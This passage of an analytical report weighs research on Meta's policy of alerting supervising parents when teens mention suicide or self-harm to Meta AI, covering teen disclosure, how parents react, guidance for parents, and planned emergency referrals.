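- A teen who mentions suicide or self-harm may be in grave danger.
- Parents often don't know.
- A parent who knows can help.
- A notice without a transcript reveals little.

Teens' risk of suicide is real but hard to judge from their words. McGillivray and colleagues note that many young people attempt suicide on impulse, so the severity of their earlier suicidal thoughts is a poor guide to whether they will make an attempt. A reviewer who waited for signs of a plan would miss some of these teens. Still, the gravest cases alone don't justify alerting parents to every ambiguous remark.

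There is good evidence that parents often don't know when their teen is thinking about suicide. Psychiatric News (2019) reported a study that asked adolescents and their parents the same questions about suicidal thoughts. Half of the parents were unaware of their teen's suicidal thoughts, and three-quarters were unaware of recurrent thoughts of death. But when parents reported that their teen had thought about suicide, 48.4% of the teens denied it. Some of those parents may have been wrong, but others probably knew something their child wouldn't admit in an interview, and an alert would tell those parents little.

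Some parents don't take in what their teen tells them. Brausch and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in hospital after a suicide attempt, of whom 62.5% had tried to talk to their parents beforehand and felt unheard. An alert might help in these families because a message from a company is harder to dismiss than a teen's passing remark, though some parents could dismiss the alert too.

Parents can help. Brausch and colleagues cite research in which parental warmth reduced the effect of suicidal thoughts. They also describe parents who first thought self-harm was attention-seeking and later regretted not stepping in sooner. But teens in the same literature often found their parents' reactions dismissive or excessive. Researchers have separately studied how parents react to alerts.

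The claim that a notice without the conversation's text reveals little is the weakest of the four. Such a notice withholds the details, but for a teen who has told nobody, the main secret is having suicidal thoughts at all, and the notice reveals that. A frightened parent could also still demand to see the teen's phone, where the conversation may still be.

### The case against notifying parents

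The opposing argument also has four premises.

- Teens who expect a parent to find out will say less.
- A teen who keeps quiet, or moves to another chatbot, is worse off.
- A teen whom an alert takes by surprise will hide more afterwards.
- Some homes are unsafe.

#### Whether teens say less

The classic experiment on confidentiality is nearly 30 years old. *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford et al., 1997) randomly assigned 562 students at three Californian high schools to hear one of three recordings of a doctor's appointment. The doctor promised unconditional confidentiality in one, promised conditional confidentiality in another, and didn't mention confidentiality in the third. The students then filled in an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

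When the doctor didn't mention confidentiality, 39% of teens were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or mental health, and 53% were willing to return. When the doctor promised confidentiality, with or without limits, those shares rose to 46.5% and 67%. More teens would return to a doctor who promised unconditional confidentiality (72%) than to one who set limits (62%), but even the limited promise did better than no mention of confidentiality. If chatbots are similar, Meta has little to gain from being vague about the limits.

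The students answered questions about an imaginary appointment and did not disclose anything. More than half were unwilling to share sensitive information even when promised confidentiality, so worry about confidentiality can't be the only thing holding teens back.

*Truth and consequences* (Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues, 2003) measured whether teens in a study would report suicidal thoughts, which is closer to Meta's situation. *Observational research with adolescents* (Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues, 2013) reports that 8% of the 12- to 17-year-olds in that study disclosed suicidal thoughts when the researchers promised confidentiality, and 1% did when the researchers said they would share the information with parents. Fox and colleagues understate this finding by saying that teens were 7% less likely to disclose. The rate was seven percentage points lower, a drop of about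 seven-eighths.

That result is striking, though it comes from one study, and the direction of the effect matters even if the effect is smaller on Instagram. It probably is smaller, because a consent form warned the teens in the study, whereas a teen on Instagram may have forgotten about the alerts.

Surveys of young people with a history of suicidal thoughts or self-harm had similar results. Fox and colleagues used Instagram advertisements to recruit up to 1,495 Americans aged 13 to 17 who had been in treatment and had harmed themselves or thought about suicide. The most common reason for not being honest with a therapist was worry that the therapist would tell their parents. McGillivray and colleagues found that 39% of 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 had never told their therapist about their suicidal thoughts. The most common reason, chosen by 133 people, was again doubt about confidentiality.

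Both samples were mostly female, and relatively few respondents were heterosexual, so the results may not hold for teens in general. NEJM Clinician reports that in an older national survey in the United States, boys who had gone without health care because of confidentiality concerns had higher rates of depressive symptoms, suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts than other boys. The teens whom an alert deters may therefore be the ones who most need help.

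However, fear of disclosure isn't always the main reason teens stay silent. In *Characterizing Silence*, Spears, Shin and Cha (2025) asked 154 US teens why they had kept suicidal thoughts from someone they otherwise confided in, usually a relative or friend. On a scale from 0 to 4, fear of unwanted treatment or other intervention averaged 1.49, fear of a negative reaction 2.41, and a group of reasons the researchers call self-reliance 2.64. The highest-scoring single answer, at 3.17, was not wanting to worry the other person.

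This helps explain why a chatbot appeals to teens, because it can't worry about them. It also means that an alert causes the worry many of these teens were trying to avoid, even in loving families. The 28% who had told no relative or friend felt closer to the person they had kept in the dark than the other teens did.

#### Whether silence or another chatbot is worse

Teens already consider privacy when choosing whom to ask. In *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a survey of high school students, 86% of those with a regular doctor said they would see that doctor about a physical illness, but only 57% would do so about pregnancy, AIDS or drug use if they wanted to keep it private.

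A teen can change chatbots much more easily than doctors. A teen who switches might not get worse answers, since Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) judged Meta AI and three rivals all unsafe for teens' mental health. But a parent who supervises the teen only on Instagram would no longer get alerts, and might be falsely reassured by their absence.

Complete silence is probably worse, because a teen who stops typing doesn't see the helpline number or the suggestion to talk to an adult. In the Australian survey, about 16% had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. For a teen like that, a message to a chatbot could be the first time they try to tell anyone.

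#### Whether teens hide more afterwards

In the survey by Fox and colleagues, 48% of teens said that a therapist had told their parents about self-harm or suicidal thoughts without permission, or had forced the teen to tell them. These teens mostly reported harm to their trust in therapists, their relationship with their parents and their mental health. Teens whose disclosures had all happened this way were the most likely to hide things from a therapist later.

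By contrast, most teens whose therapists had told parents only with permission, or had helped the teen tell them, reported no effect on their relationships or symptoms, and many said they had become more open in therapy. The harm therefore seems to depend more on how parents find out than on whether they know. However, the teens judged these effects themselves, in hindsight, and those whose therapists told parents without permission may have been the most unwell to begin with.

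Meta's alert is closer to the harmful kind of disclosure, because nobody asks the teen's permission at the time or helps them tell their parents first.

#### Whether the home is safe

Ruiz-Canela and colleagues warn that telling parents about a teen's suicidal thoughts may increase the danger if the situation at home caused the distress. They are discussing research studies, in which they would let investigators withhold this information from parents in extreme cases, such as abuse.

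It is unclear how many supervised teens live in homes like this. Families that agree on supervision may get on better than average, but a controlling parent also has more reason to insist on it. *Understanding adolescents’ perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care* points out that studies requiring a parent's permission tend to leave out teens with less family support. Evidence from such studies that parents help may therefore come disproportionately from supportive families.

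### How far the evidence applies to chatbots

Many young people could be affected. OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025) cites a study in which one in eight adolescents and young adults used chatbots for mental health advice. But nearly all the research on confidentiality is about doctors, therapists and researchers.

A little evidence on software comes from *No prediction without prevention*, which asked people in several countries about a digital tool that would estimate a teen's risk of depression. Nine adolescents, most of those asked in Brazil and Nepal, said that teens would answer honestly only if the results stayed confidential. They were thinking of classmates, teachers, universities and employers, not parents.

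Teens chatting on Instagram late at night can easily forget that anyone else could read the conversation, whereas teens in a therapist's office can see the person who might tell their parents. The possibility of an alert may therefore deter fewer teens than a therapist's warning does, but an alert will surprise more of those who weren't deterred. Reminding teens more often that their parents could be alerted would be fairer to them, though it would also make more of them hold back.

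A lost disclosure also does less harm when the listener is a chatbot. A therapist who never hears about suicidal thoughts can't treat them, whereas Meta AI would only have offered a helpline and some encouragement. This favors the alerts, and a rough calculation shows how much the case for them depends on it.

Suppose 100 supervised teens would mention suicide to Meta AI if there were no alerts, and the classifier and reviewers catch everyone who does. If the alerts deter half of them, 50 parents find out and 50 teens miss the chatbot's reply. The policy then does more good than harm if telling a parent helps more, on average, than the reply would have. If the alerts deter seven in eight, as in the study by Lothen-Kline and colleagues, about 12 parents find out and 88 teens miss the reply, so telling a parent would have to help about seven times as much as the reply.

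Seven times could be realistic, because a parent can stay with a teen overnight and arrange treatment, whereas a teen can easily ignore a helpline number. But the average has to include parents who respond badly. Meta could measure part of this by comparing how often supervised teens mentioned suicide to Meta AI before and after July, though a fall could also mean fewer of them were in distress.

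### Hard cases

Suppose a girl's stepfather supervises her account, and she tells Meta AI that she wants to die because of what he does when he has been drinking. An alert would go to him. The chat shows why she fears him, but Meta has described no rule that lets a reviewer withhold the alert or send it to someone else. Only one adult can supervise a teen, so her mother wouldn't get it. A therapist who heard the same thing could keep it from the stepfather and involve child protection services.

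Leaving the chat out of the alert only partly protects a gay teen who hasn't come out at home. The alert doesn't mention sexuality, but the parent will probably first ask why the teen was discussing suicide or self-harm, and the teen will have to answer or invent something. *Free Testing and PrEP without Outing Myself to Parents* asked adolescent males who have sex with men whether they would join a trial of medicine that prevents HIV. More than half worried that taking a daily pill would make their parents ask about their sex lives, and one expected to "most likely be disowned" if his family found out. Those with greater concerns about confidentiality were less willing to take part.

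Meta applies the same alert rule from age 13 until supervision ends at 18, but a 17-year-old may be mature enough to decide who finds out about these conversations. Ruiz-Canela and colleagues cite a US study in which 14-year-olds handled hypothetical treatment decisions about as competently as adults, and they note that British teens under 16 can consent to some treatment without a parent if they are mature enough. But judging your own safety during a crisis is harder than weighing a hypothetical treatment, and clinicians sometimes override adults who are in immediate danger. A 17-year-old therefore has a strong claim to choose who finds out, but less of a claim to keep everyone from knowing.

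Callum's remark is a different kind of hard case because he may not have disclosed anything. Teens in the survey by Fox and colleagues often held back because they feared a therapist would assume they were suicidal at that moment. An alert about one ambiguous sentence would confirm that fear.

### Telling someone else, or asking the teen first

Meta AI's replies let a distressed teen choose between a parent and another trusted adult, but the alert always goes to the supervising parent. When families set up supervision, Meta could let them name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counselor, and let the teen decide whether that adult or the parent should hear about a crisis.

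This would help the girl with the stepfather if he couldn't veto her choice. But a teen might pick an 18-year-old friend who promises to keep quiet, or an adult who is exploiting them, so Meta would need some way to check the choice. An aunt may also be unable to arrange treatment without the parents.

The notice could go to a professional instead of a parent. *Increasing access to mental health supports for 12–17-year-old Indigenous youth* describes a planned Canadian trial of a mental-health app in which researchers tell participants about the limits of confidentiality when they enroll. If a teen then reports recent suicidal thoughts in the trial's screening questions, a research assistant notifies a case manager at a clinical service, who has training and is less likely to panic. Meta would struggle to do this worldwide because most teens have no case manager.

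Asking the teen first would be easier to build. Meta AI could ask Callum what he meant. If his answer was still worrying, it could tell him that his mother would get an alert in half an hour and offer to help him work out what to say to her before then. That would be closer to the disclosures that teens in the survey by Fox and colleagues found harmless or even useful.

A teen could use the half hour to end supervision, but Meta could send the alert anyway. A teen could also deny everything, which is harder to handle because a reviewer would have to decide whether to believe the denial. A teen at imminent risk may not have half an hour, so in those cases Meta would have to contact someone immediately, whatever the teen wanted.

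## How parents respond to an alert

Whether an alert helps a teen depends on what the parent does next. When Meta announced its search alerts in February 2026, critics and supporters disagreed mainly about how parents would respond. Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation called the alerts "flimsy" and said they would leave parents "panicked and ill-prepared" for the conversations to come, as O'Sullivan (2026) reported in *London charity criticises Instagram's new parent alerts*. He also wanted Instagram to fix its algorithms, which parents cannot change and which he said still showed harmful content to young people.

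In Meta's announcement of the alerts, Sameer Hinduja, co-director of the Cyberbullying Research Center, wrote in support that "empowering a parent to step in can be extremely important". Vicki Shotbolt, chief executive of the British family organization Parent Zone, expected the alerts to give parents "greater peace of mind", since they would know if their teen was looking for this material. However, that benefit is for parents who get no alert, and their reassurance is weak because a system can miss cases.

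In *Instagram Releases Alerts for Parents When Teens Search for Self-Harm/ Suicide Terms*, SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, welcomed the guidance that comes with the alerts but wanted a trusted adult to explain to teens why the alerts exist, so that teens don't see them as punishment.

The best evidence on how parents react comes from people who had already received suicide alerts from a different company.

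### The MMGuardian survey

Burke and colleagues surveyed parents who subscribed to MMGuardian, a paid app that runs on a child's phone. It scans text messages, popular social media apps and web browsing, and alerts the parent when it detects a possible suicide risk.

The researchers recruited parents across the United States between December 2022 and June 2023, through a notice in the app and by email. Parents qualified if they had received a suicide alert in the past 48 hours and it had caused them some concern. Of the 1,463 who began the screening questions, 938 qualified and 421 enrolled. Of those, 290 finished at least three-quarters of the survey. The researchers then removed 73 who said they had felt no concern once they reviewed the alert, which left 217 parents.

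These parents were better prepared than most. About three-quarters of their children had received mental-health treatment at some point, and almost two-thirds were receiving it at the time. More than half of the parents had had suicidal thoughts themselves, and 22% had attempted suicide. They had received an average of about 15 suicide alerts from the app, although a few parents who received very many raised that average. The parents were 84% women and 87% white, and their children were 14 on average.

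Even so, 69 parents (32%) first learned from this alert that their child might be at risk of suicide or self-harm. Nineteen of them had received earlier alerts from the app and had presumably dismissed them. So at least some parents still take an alert seriously after several that didn't worry them.

About 70% of parents opened the alerts within five minutes, and only about 5% took longer than eight hours. If parents who receive Meta's alerts respond as quickly, most of the delay between a teen's message and a parent's response will come from Meta's review. Just over half of the parents started the survey on the day they saw the alert, so they were describing recent reactions, whereas earlier studies often relied on memories of events long past.

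### What parents felt and did

Parents rated their feelings from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Nervousness had the highest average, at 2.05, followed by sadness (1.69), feeling stupid (1.42), confusion (1.38) and guilt (1.31). Anger averaged only 0.56. Parents were worried, but most did not seem to be in a panic. Answers varied widely, however, so some parents were probably far more frightened than average.

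Among the parents' thoughts that Burke and colleagues measured, "We'll get through this" scored highest, at 2.92, although they describe self-blame as the strongest reaction. "I am responsible" came second at 2.5, but a parent could mean by this that it is their job to help. "This is my fault", which is harder to read in a positive way, averaged 0.9. Few parents thought that their child was manipulating them or wanted attention.

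The most common responses were telling the child they loved them, talking to learn more, treating the child's feelings as real and understandable, helping with coping skills, and discussing mental health. The least common were punishing the child, ignoring the matter, and calling 911 or going to an emergency room.

| What parents did after the alert | Share of parents |
|---|---|
| Asked directly about suicidal thoughts | 76% |
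| Asked directly about self-harm | 74% |
| Limited the time the child spent alone | Nearly half |
| Secured dangerous items at home | About a third |
| Limited the child's use of a phone or device | Nearly a third |
| Limited time with friends | Just under 10% |

Most of these responses are what a clinician would hope for, and they are evidence against the claim that alerts leave parents helpless. But about a quarter of these parents were worried and still didn't ask about suicidal thoughts, so they had little basis for judging how urgent the situation was. Some may have feared that asking would put the idea in their child's head, though research doesn't support that fear.

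Burke and colleagues warn that a teen may experience phone restrictions as punishment for having suicidal thoughts and say less next time. Restrictions can also cut the teen off from friends and from helplines that work by text message. A parent may still have good reason to limit a phone, for instance if someone is sending the teen harmful messages.

### Closeness and trust

About 72% of parents said the alert had brought them and their child closer. For the relationship as a whole, 62% reported a positive effect and 35% no effect, so very few thought the alert had harmed it. Yet about a quarter said it had damaged their child's trust in them.

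A parent can honestly give both answers. Suppose Callum's mother gets an alert, and she and Callum talk until midnight. She may feel closer to him than she has in months, while he is glad that she cares but decides to stop using Instagram for his chats. She would notice the closeness at once, but because she can't read his chats, she might not notice for a long time that he had stopped confiding in the chatbot. The true share of teens who lost trust could therefore be higher than a quarter.

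Parents who share care of a child may also disagree about how to respond. Among the 186 who shared care with someone else, 18.5% reported little or no agreement with that person about the child's risk and what to do. Meta sends alerts only to supervising parents, so a parent who isn't linked to the teen's account would have to hear about one from someone else in the family.

### How far the survey applies to Meta's alerts

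The survey's limits mostly make alerts look better than they may be. Burke and colleagues did not survey teens, so every statement about a child's trust or closeness is a parent's impression. Parents who had just shouted at their child may have been less willing to report it, or to take part at all. The survey also had no comparison group. Some of these parents would have had a good talk with their child that week without an alert, particularly if the child was already in therapy. Most parents answered within days, which was too early to know whether their teen would confide in them again.

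The survey excluded parents who felt no concern, which made sense for studying how parents react to perceived risk but left most false alarms out of the results. Burke and colleagues say future research should examine how false alarms affect families. The survey does not show whether a needless alert makes a teen more or less likely to speak up later.

Subscribers had also chosen to monitor their child closely, and many probably did so because they were already worried. Some parents on Instagram have made a similar choice, but others may have turned on supervision just to set a time limit, and a suicide alert would surprise them more. The survey doesn't separately report the reactions of the 69 parents who hadn't known of any risk, whose answers would best test Burrows's claim.

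Parents may respond differently to Meta's alerts than to MMGuardian's. MMGuardian sets its software to be highly sensitive, and the paper mentions no human check before an alert goes out. Meta's reviewers read each flagged chat first, so fewer of its alerts should be obvious mistakes. Teens on Instagram have also agreed to supervision, though not specifically to the alerts, so the alerts may damage trust less.

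The most important difference is probably what the parent can see. Parents in the survey reviewed the information in the alert, and Burke and colleagues note that these parents could quickly recognize slang or a remark about somebody else. Because Meta withholds the conversation, every mistaken alert leads to a difficult talk with the teen or leaves the parent worrying but saying nothing.

Parents would like more context than Meta gives them. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology real excerpts from young people's chats on Character.AI. Parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide as high risk, while experts looked for a pattern over time. Parents wanted notices with context, summaries of risky exchanges and practical guidance for talking to their child afterwards, but experts preferred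 to involve parents only in a crisis. Meta's alert includes the guidance but not the context. If one ambiguous sentence from Callum is enough to trigger it, Meta is judging risk more like the parents than the experts.

The same paper cites a study of children's reviews of parental-control apps, in which 76% of reviews gave one star and children said the apps harmed their relationship with their parents. Annoyed users are more likely to leave reviews, and these apps do far more than send alerts. Even so, the children were describing the same kind of software that most parents in the MMGuardian survey said had brought them closer to their children.

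### Which responses help and which discourage teens

*How Do Young Women Perceive Adult Responses* (Rheinberger, Mahony and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 27 Australian women aged 18 to 24 who had harmed themselves. More than half had felt dismissed by a parent, clinician or other adult. Parents had ignored the self-harm, joked about it or become visibly angry. One woman said her parents saw her injuries and never mentioned them again, which taught her that self-harm was something to hide. Some participants said they had harmed themselves more severely or attempted suicide after feeling dismissed.

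Reacting too strongly also caused problems. Some women became reluctant to talk when their parents kept checking for new injuries, questioned them like suspects or got more upset than the women were themselves. But one participant, who felt numb, wanted an adult to show strong feelings because it would have helped her understand her own. The same response won't suit every teen, though showing concern without making the teen responsible for it seems to be a good start.

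These women were recalling past experiences, all had a mental-health diagnosis, and many of the adults they described were clinicians. Other research suggests the same about parents. *Facilitators and Barriers of Adolescent Self‐Disclosure Across Different Confidants* reviews studies in which teens disliked it when parents reacted to a disclosure with sadness or worry. It also cites a study that observed parents and teens discussing a conflict for ten minutes. Teens whose parents validated them more tended to open up about their feelings sooner.

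Practical help may not be enough to keep a teen talking. Rheinberger and colleagues cite a study in which people who received more emotional support after disclosing self-harm, such as understanding without judgment, were more willing to disclose again. Offers to find a counselor or get medical help made no such difference, although people found them helpful too. A parent who books a therapist after an alert has done something important, but may still need to listen to the teen.

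There is also good reason to involve adults. In one study, self-harm became less severe only among young people who had told an adult, not among those who had told a friend. But those young people chose to tell someone. An alert informs a parent without the teen making that choice, so the benefit may not carry over.

School staff and adolescents give less favorable accounts of parents than those in the MMGuardian survey. School staff in *Principles of practice for a whole school approach to self-harm* (2025) described parents whose first reactions were angry, dismissive or disbelieving. In *The dynamic developmental process of adolescent non-suicidal self-injury disclosure* (2025), adolescents described mothers as more anxious and critical than fathers, but the finding that fathers were supportive rests on three remarks. Burke and colleagues surveyed parents, most of them mothers, who mostly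 reported validating their children. The two studies may differ because they covered different families, or because one relied mainly on mothers' accounts and the other on adolescents' accounts.

Family relationships may also affect which parents get alerts. *The Relationship Between Family Dynamics and Help-Seeking and Disclosure of Adolescent Self-Harm* (2025), a population survey, found that teens aged 14 to 17 in families with more conflict and harsher parenting seemed less willing to tell relatives about suicidal thoughts and more inclined to seek help online. The pattern didn't hold for self-harm without suicidal intent. If these teens turn to Meta AI, some alerts will reach the parents who are least likely to respond well.

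Two further steps, securing dangerous items and monitoring the teen, depend less on how the conversation goes. Burke and colleagues call securing dangerous items an effective way to reduce suicide risk, and parents are best placed to do it at home. Burke and colleagues also cite a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 US high school students, in which those who felt their parents monitored them more reported fewer suicide attempts. That doesn't prove that monitoring prevents attempts, since teens who get on well with their parents may both accept more monitoring and be at lower risk.

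### Whether guidance for parents changes outcomes

*Health System Stakeholder Perspectives on a Text-Based Intervention for Caregivers* (2026) notes that many parents feel overwhelmed and unsure how to support their child after an emergency visit for suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt, even though they already know about the crisis. This supports Burrows's view that parents are ill-prepared, but better guidance might help them.

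The most encouraging evidence comes from a small randomized trial of 120 parents whose teens, aged 13 to 17, had come to an emergency department at risk of suicide (Czyz, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2025, *Building toward a text-based intervention for parents of suicidal adolescents*). Some parents received daily texts for six weeks encouraging them to take recommended safety steps, and a control group did not. At 12 weeks, the parents who received texts were taking more of those steps, by about half a standard deviation, and their teens' rate of suicide attempts was roughly a quarter of the control group's.

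The trial was too small to estimate that effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the rate of attempts runs from 4% to 94%, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. The University of Michigan plans to enroll 420 adolescents in a larger trial, according to FindATrial's *Text-message support for parents after their teen's ER visit for suicide risk*. Six weeks of daily messages after a hospital visit is also much more support than the resources attached to one alert.

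*A coach-supported, digital parenting programme for parents of adolescents* (2026) also found promising results for an online program with a coach for parents of at-risk teens. Parents felt more able to respond to suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and their teens reported more emotional support from them. Parents and teens both reported that the teens were less anxious. Parents also reported less depression in the teens, but the teens did not, which is another reason to be careful with studies that ask only parents. The pilot was small and had no control group, so some of the improvement might have happened without the program.

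Burke's team is developing guidance for parents who receive alerts. In an interview for *Research that is Changing How Parents Respond to Suicide Risk* (Varney, 2025), Burke said that alerts often come without clear advice on what to do next. The researchers plan self-guided lessons of 15 to 30 minutes, with short reminders when an alert arrives. They will test whether the program reduces teens' self-reported suicidal thoughts, according to *Helping Parents Navigate Child Suicide Risk*, published by MRI, which funded the MMGuardian survey.

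### Meta's guidance to parents

Meta says it sends expert resources with each chat alert, but it has not published them as a set. The closest public guide is Meta's *Social media and suicide prevention* (2024), which draws on advice from Orygen, an Australian youth mental-health organization, and Forefront, a US suicide-prevention group. Meta may send parents something newer or better, but most of the 2024 advice fits the evidence.

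| Response | Evidence | Meta's 2024 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Listen without judging | Young people are more willing to disclose again | Recommends it, and advises against rushing to offer solutions |
| Ask directly about suicide | Asking doesn't increase the risk | Recommends it and suggests wording |
| Stay calm | Visible distress can discourage teens | Tells parents not to panic if the answer is yes |
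| Secure dangerous items | Reduces suicide risk | Recommends it if the teen has a plan and access to the means |
| Arrange further help | Useful, but no substitute for emotional support | Suggests a counselor, health professional or helpline |

The advice on dangerous items is too narrow because many attempts are impulsive, and a parent who waits to hear about a plan may act too late. In her interview with Varney, Burke lists keeping the home safe among the basic skills for parents of a child at risk, and she doesn't limit this to children who have a plan.

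The guide is also written for parents whose teen has shown them warning signs or asked to talk. A parent who gets an alert has a harder task, because the teen told a chatbot and may not realize anyone else knows. The guide doesn't cover how to explain the alert to the teen. Callum's mother could start by telling him that Instagram sent her an alert, that she hasn't seen what he wrote, and that she wants to know how he is.

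The guide also doesn't cover false alarms or how to limit a phone without making it feel like a punishment. It tells parents that teens shouldn't expect punishment for being honest, but only in a section about dangerous online challenges. MMGuardian's page for parents who receive a suicide alert handles errors better. It warns that the alert may be a mistake and suggests telling the child about 988, the US crisis line, even if it is. The page also explains how to look for a therapist, but it gives less help than Meta does with what to say.

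Meta's Australian version of the guide lists only American helplines, although Australia was one of the first four countries to get the chat alerts. Australian parents would have to search for a local number. Meta could easily add Australian helplines, and it could also give parents the guide when they set up supervision, so that they can read it before an alert.

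## Contacting emergency services

Parents may not read an alert in time, and many teens have no supervising parent to receive one. In July 2026, Meta said it was "building the ability" to contact emergency services itself when an adult's or teen's conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide.

Meta's post describes only the parent alerts as live, although Deschamps reported that Meta said it had also launched tools to alert first responders. ConnectSafely noted the same day that Meta hadn't explained when or how the emergency referrals would start. Meta doesn't appear to have announced a launch since then, so as of early December 2026 the referrals are best treated as a plan.

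### How a referral differs from an alert

| | Chat alert | Planned emergency referral |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Possible risk of suicide or self-harm; if in doubt, Meta sends the alert | Imminent risk of suicide |
| Recipient | The supervising parent | Emergency services |
| Consent | Parent and teen both accept supervision | None that Meta has mentioned |
| Who is covered | Supervised teens | Adults and teens |
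| Likely consequence | A talk at home | A visit from police or paramedics, and possibly a hospital |

Referrals to emergency services wouldn't depend on parental supervision, so they could help teens whose parents never set it up, who gave a false adult age, or who use a second account. They would leave out teens who injure themselves without wanting to die. They would also leave out most teens with suicidal thoughts, because most aren't in immediate danger.

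Meta hasn't said whether a person will review each chat before it is referred to emergency services. Skipping that step would be risky because imminent danger is even rarer than suicidal thoughts, so a referral is more likely to be a false alarm.

### How Facebook and Instagram find people at risk

The plan builds on a system that Meta, then called Facebook, developed for public and semi-public posts. At first the company relied on users to report worrying posts by their friends. Facebook's *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools* (2017) announced a limited US test of software that could find such posts before anyone reported them. That November, the company began extending the software to other countries. Rosen (2017) said in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* that the software had led to more than 100 wellness checks in the previous month, in which police or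 other responders visit someone to find out whether they are safe.

The engineers' main difficulty was that people use words like "die" and "kill" casually. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) reports that early versions of the software flagged too many harmless posts to be useful. The team taught the software to distinguish real warnings from posts that only resemble them by training it on posts that users had reported as suicidal but reviewers had judged harmless, such as complaints about homework.

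The software then scored the text of a post and its comments, and combined those scores with details such as the time of day. If the total was high enough, the post went to a reviewer. Comments helped separate urgent cases from others. Facebook (2018) found that people in imminent danger tended to get replies like "Tell me where you are", while people in less urgent trouble got replies like "Call anytime".

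Meta has since marked both 2018 descriptions as possibly outdated, but Meta's *Suicide prevention* still lists concerned comments among the signals. Friends can't see a chat with Meta AI, so Meta will have to manage without their reports and comments, which Facebook called the strongest signal it had. One advantage of a chatbot is that it can ask a follow-up question.

Trained staff review the flagged posts. They can show the person helpline numbers and suggest contacting a friend, or call local emergency services if the danger seems imminent. Software puts the most worrying reports at the front of the queue, and Rosen said these reached local authorities twice as quickly as others. The company also automated the search for contact details for the right responders, which saves time when the reviewer and the person at risk are in different countries.

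### What the figure of 19,000 referrals means

Meta says it made over 19,000 emergency referrals worldwide in 2025, or about 52 a day, based on Facebook and Instagram posts. In 2018 it made 3,500, or about ten a day, according to *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems* (Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues, 2021). The increase doesn't necessarily mean that more users are in danger. Meta may be finding more of those who are, working with police in more places, or referring less certain cases.

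Meta's software may identify most of the people the company refers for help. Software detected more than 80% of the US accounts that the company escalated to local organizations and emergency services between August and October 2020, according to *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020). Friends might have reported some of these people eventually, but possibly too late.

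The 19,000 figure counts the times Meta contacted emergency services. It doesn't show how often responders found the person, how many of those people were really at risk, or what happened to them afterwards. Meta also doesn't say how many were teens. The figure covers posts, and people may tell a chatbot things they would never post, so it is a poor guide to how many referrals Meta AI will produce.

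### Legal limits

Facebook left the European Union out of the 2017 expansion. In November 2020 it began using some of the software there, but only to make posts less visible or, when the software's confidence was very high, to remove them. It could not send flagged posts to the human reviewers who decide whether to call for help.

The obstacle was the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which gives health data extra protection. Instagram's European policy director, Tara Hopkins, said regulators could consider a reviewer's judgment about whether a user needs help to be a "mental health assessment", according to the Irish Examiner's *Instagram brings enhanced self-harm content detection tools to the UK*. Hopkins said Instagram could still combine software and human review if another user had reported the post. Celedonia and colleagues overstate the restriction when they say the EU banned the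 algorithm.

The UK allowed the full system in April 2022, after talks between Meta, the health department and the data protection regulator. The EU restriction was still in place then, but may have ended since. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), which covers the EU, describes technology that selects content for human review and prioritizes posts about suicide, but this could also refer to posts that users have reported.

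This matters more for chats than for posts, because nobody else is in the chat to report it. If Meta may review only what another user reports, it can't make emergency referrals from Meta AI conversations in the EU. The restriction could also delay the chat alerts that Meta has promised supervising parents there by the end of the year, because a person reviews every flagged chat. Families that use supervision could give specific consent to that review, but adults who talk to Meta AI won't have given it unless Meta asks them beforehand.

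HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers hospitals and insurers but generally not social media companies. Celedonia and colleagues argue that these companies should have legal duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality, as doctors do. They also cite the legal scholar Mason Marks, who argues that police searches based on opaque suicide predictions may violate the constitutional protection against warrantless searches.

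In some countries, a referral could expose the person to punishment. In the Stanford lecture *Suicide and Self-Harm*, Stamos (2026) asks whether a report to the police could lead to an arrest instead of a wellness check. Meta would need to answer that question for every country where it offers referrals, and in some the right decision may be not to call the police.

### How often police reach the person

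The most detailed public figures come from Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, where police have worked with Meta since 2022. Meta alerts a police social media center by phone and email. Officers there usually receive a phone number linked to the account, use it to trace the person's location, and pass the details to the local police. They aim to arrive within 15 minutes.

Greater Kashmir, citing an official statement, reported that the center received nearly 740 alerts between January 2023 and mid-June 2024 and that police saved 457 lives, or about 62% of alerts. Police said that in the other cases the location was unclear or crowded, the person was in another state, or the phone was off.

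Later totals are harder to interpret. Knocksense's *From alerts to action* gave almost 1,200 alerts and 1,024 lives saved in just over two years. That is about 460 more alerts but 567 more lives than in the 2024 figures, so the police may have changed how they count. NDTV reported a total of 1,915 lives saved by 20 January 2026, and The Tribune reported 3,011 by the end of May. These totals mean the police were claiming more than eight lives a day in 2026, compared with fewer than one a day in the first period. Meta may have been sending many more alerts, or the police may have been using a more generous definition of a saved life.

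A person who survives after a police visit might have survived without it. *Meta Flagged A Suicide Post. Police Had Minutes To Save The Man* (Srivastava, 2026) describes a case in which officers went door to door with a college student's photo, afraid that they were too late. She told them she had posted a video only to get views. The head of the social media center told Srivastava that police had reached everyone in time, which is hard to reconcile with the official statement about people they never reached.

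Still, some of the visits very probably prevented deaths. One alert about a 22-year-old man arrived shortly before midnight, minutes after he posted. Within five minutes, police traced him to a house two kilometers away, where he was in immediate danger and his parents didn't know anything was wrong. Another alert concerned a 19-year-old whose phone number was registered to someone else. An officer reached the village in 16 minutes but had to show the teenager's video to residents until the village head helped identify the house. The search probably saved his life, but it also revealed his crisis to his neighbors.

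### Visits that nobody asked for

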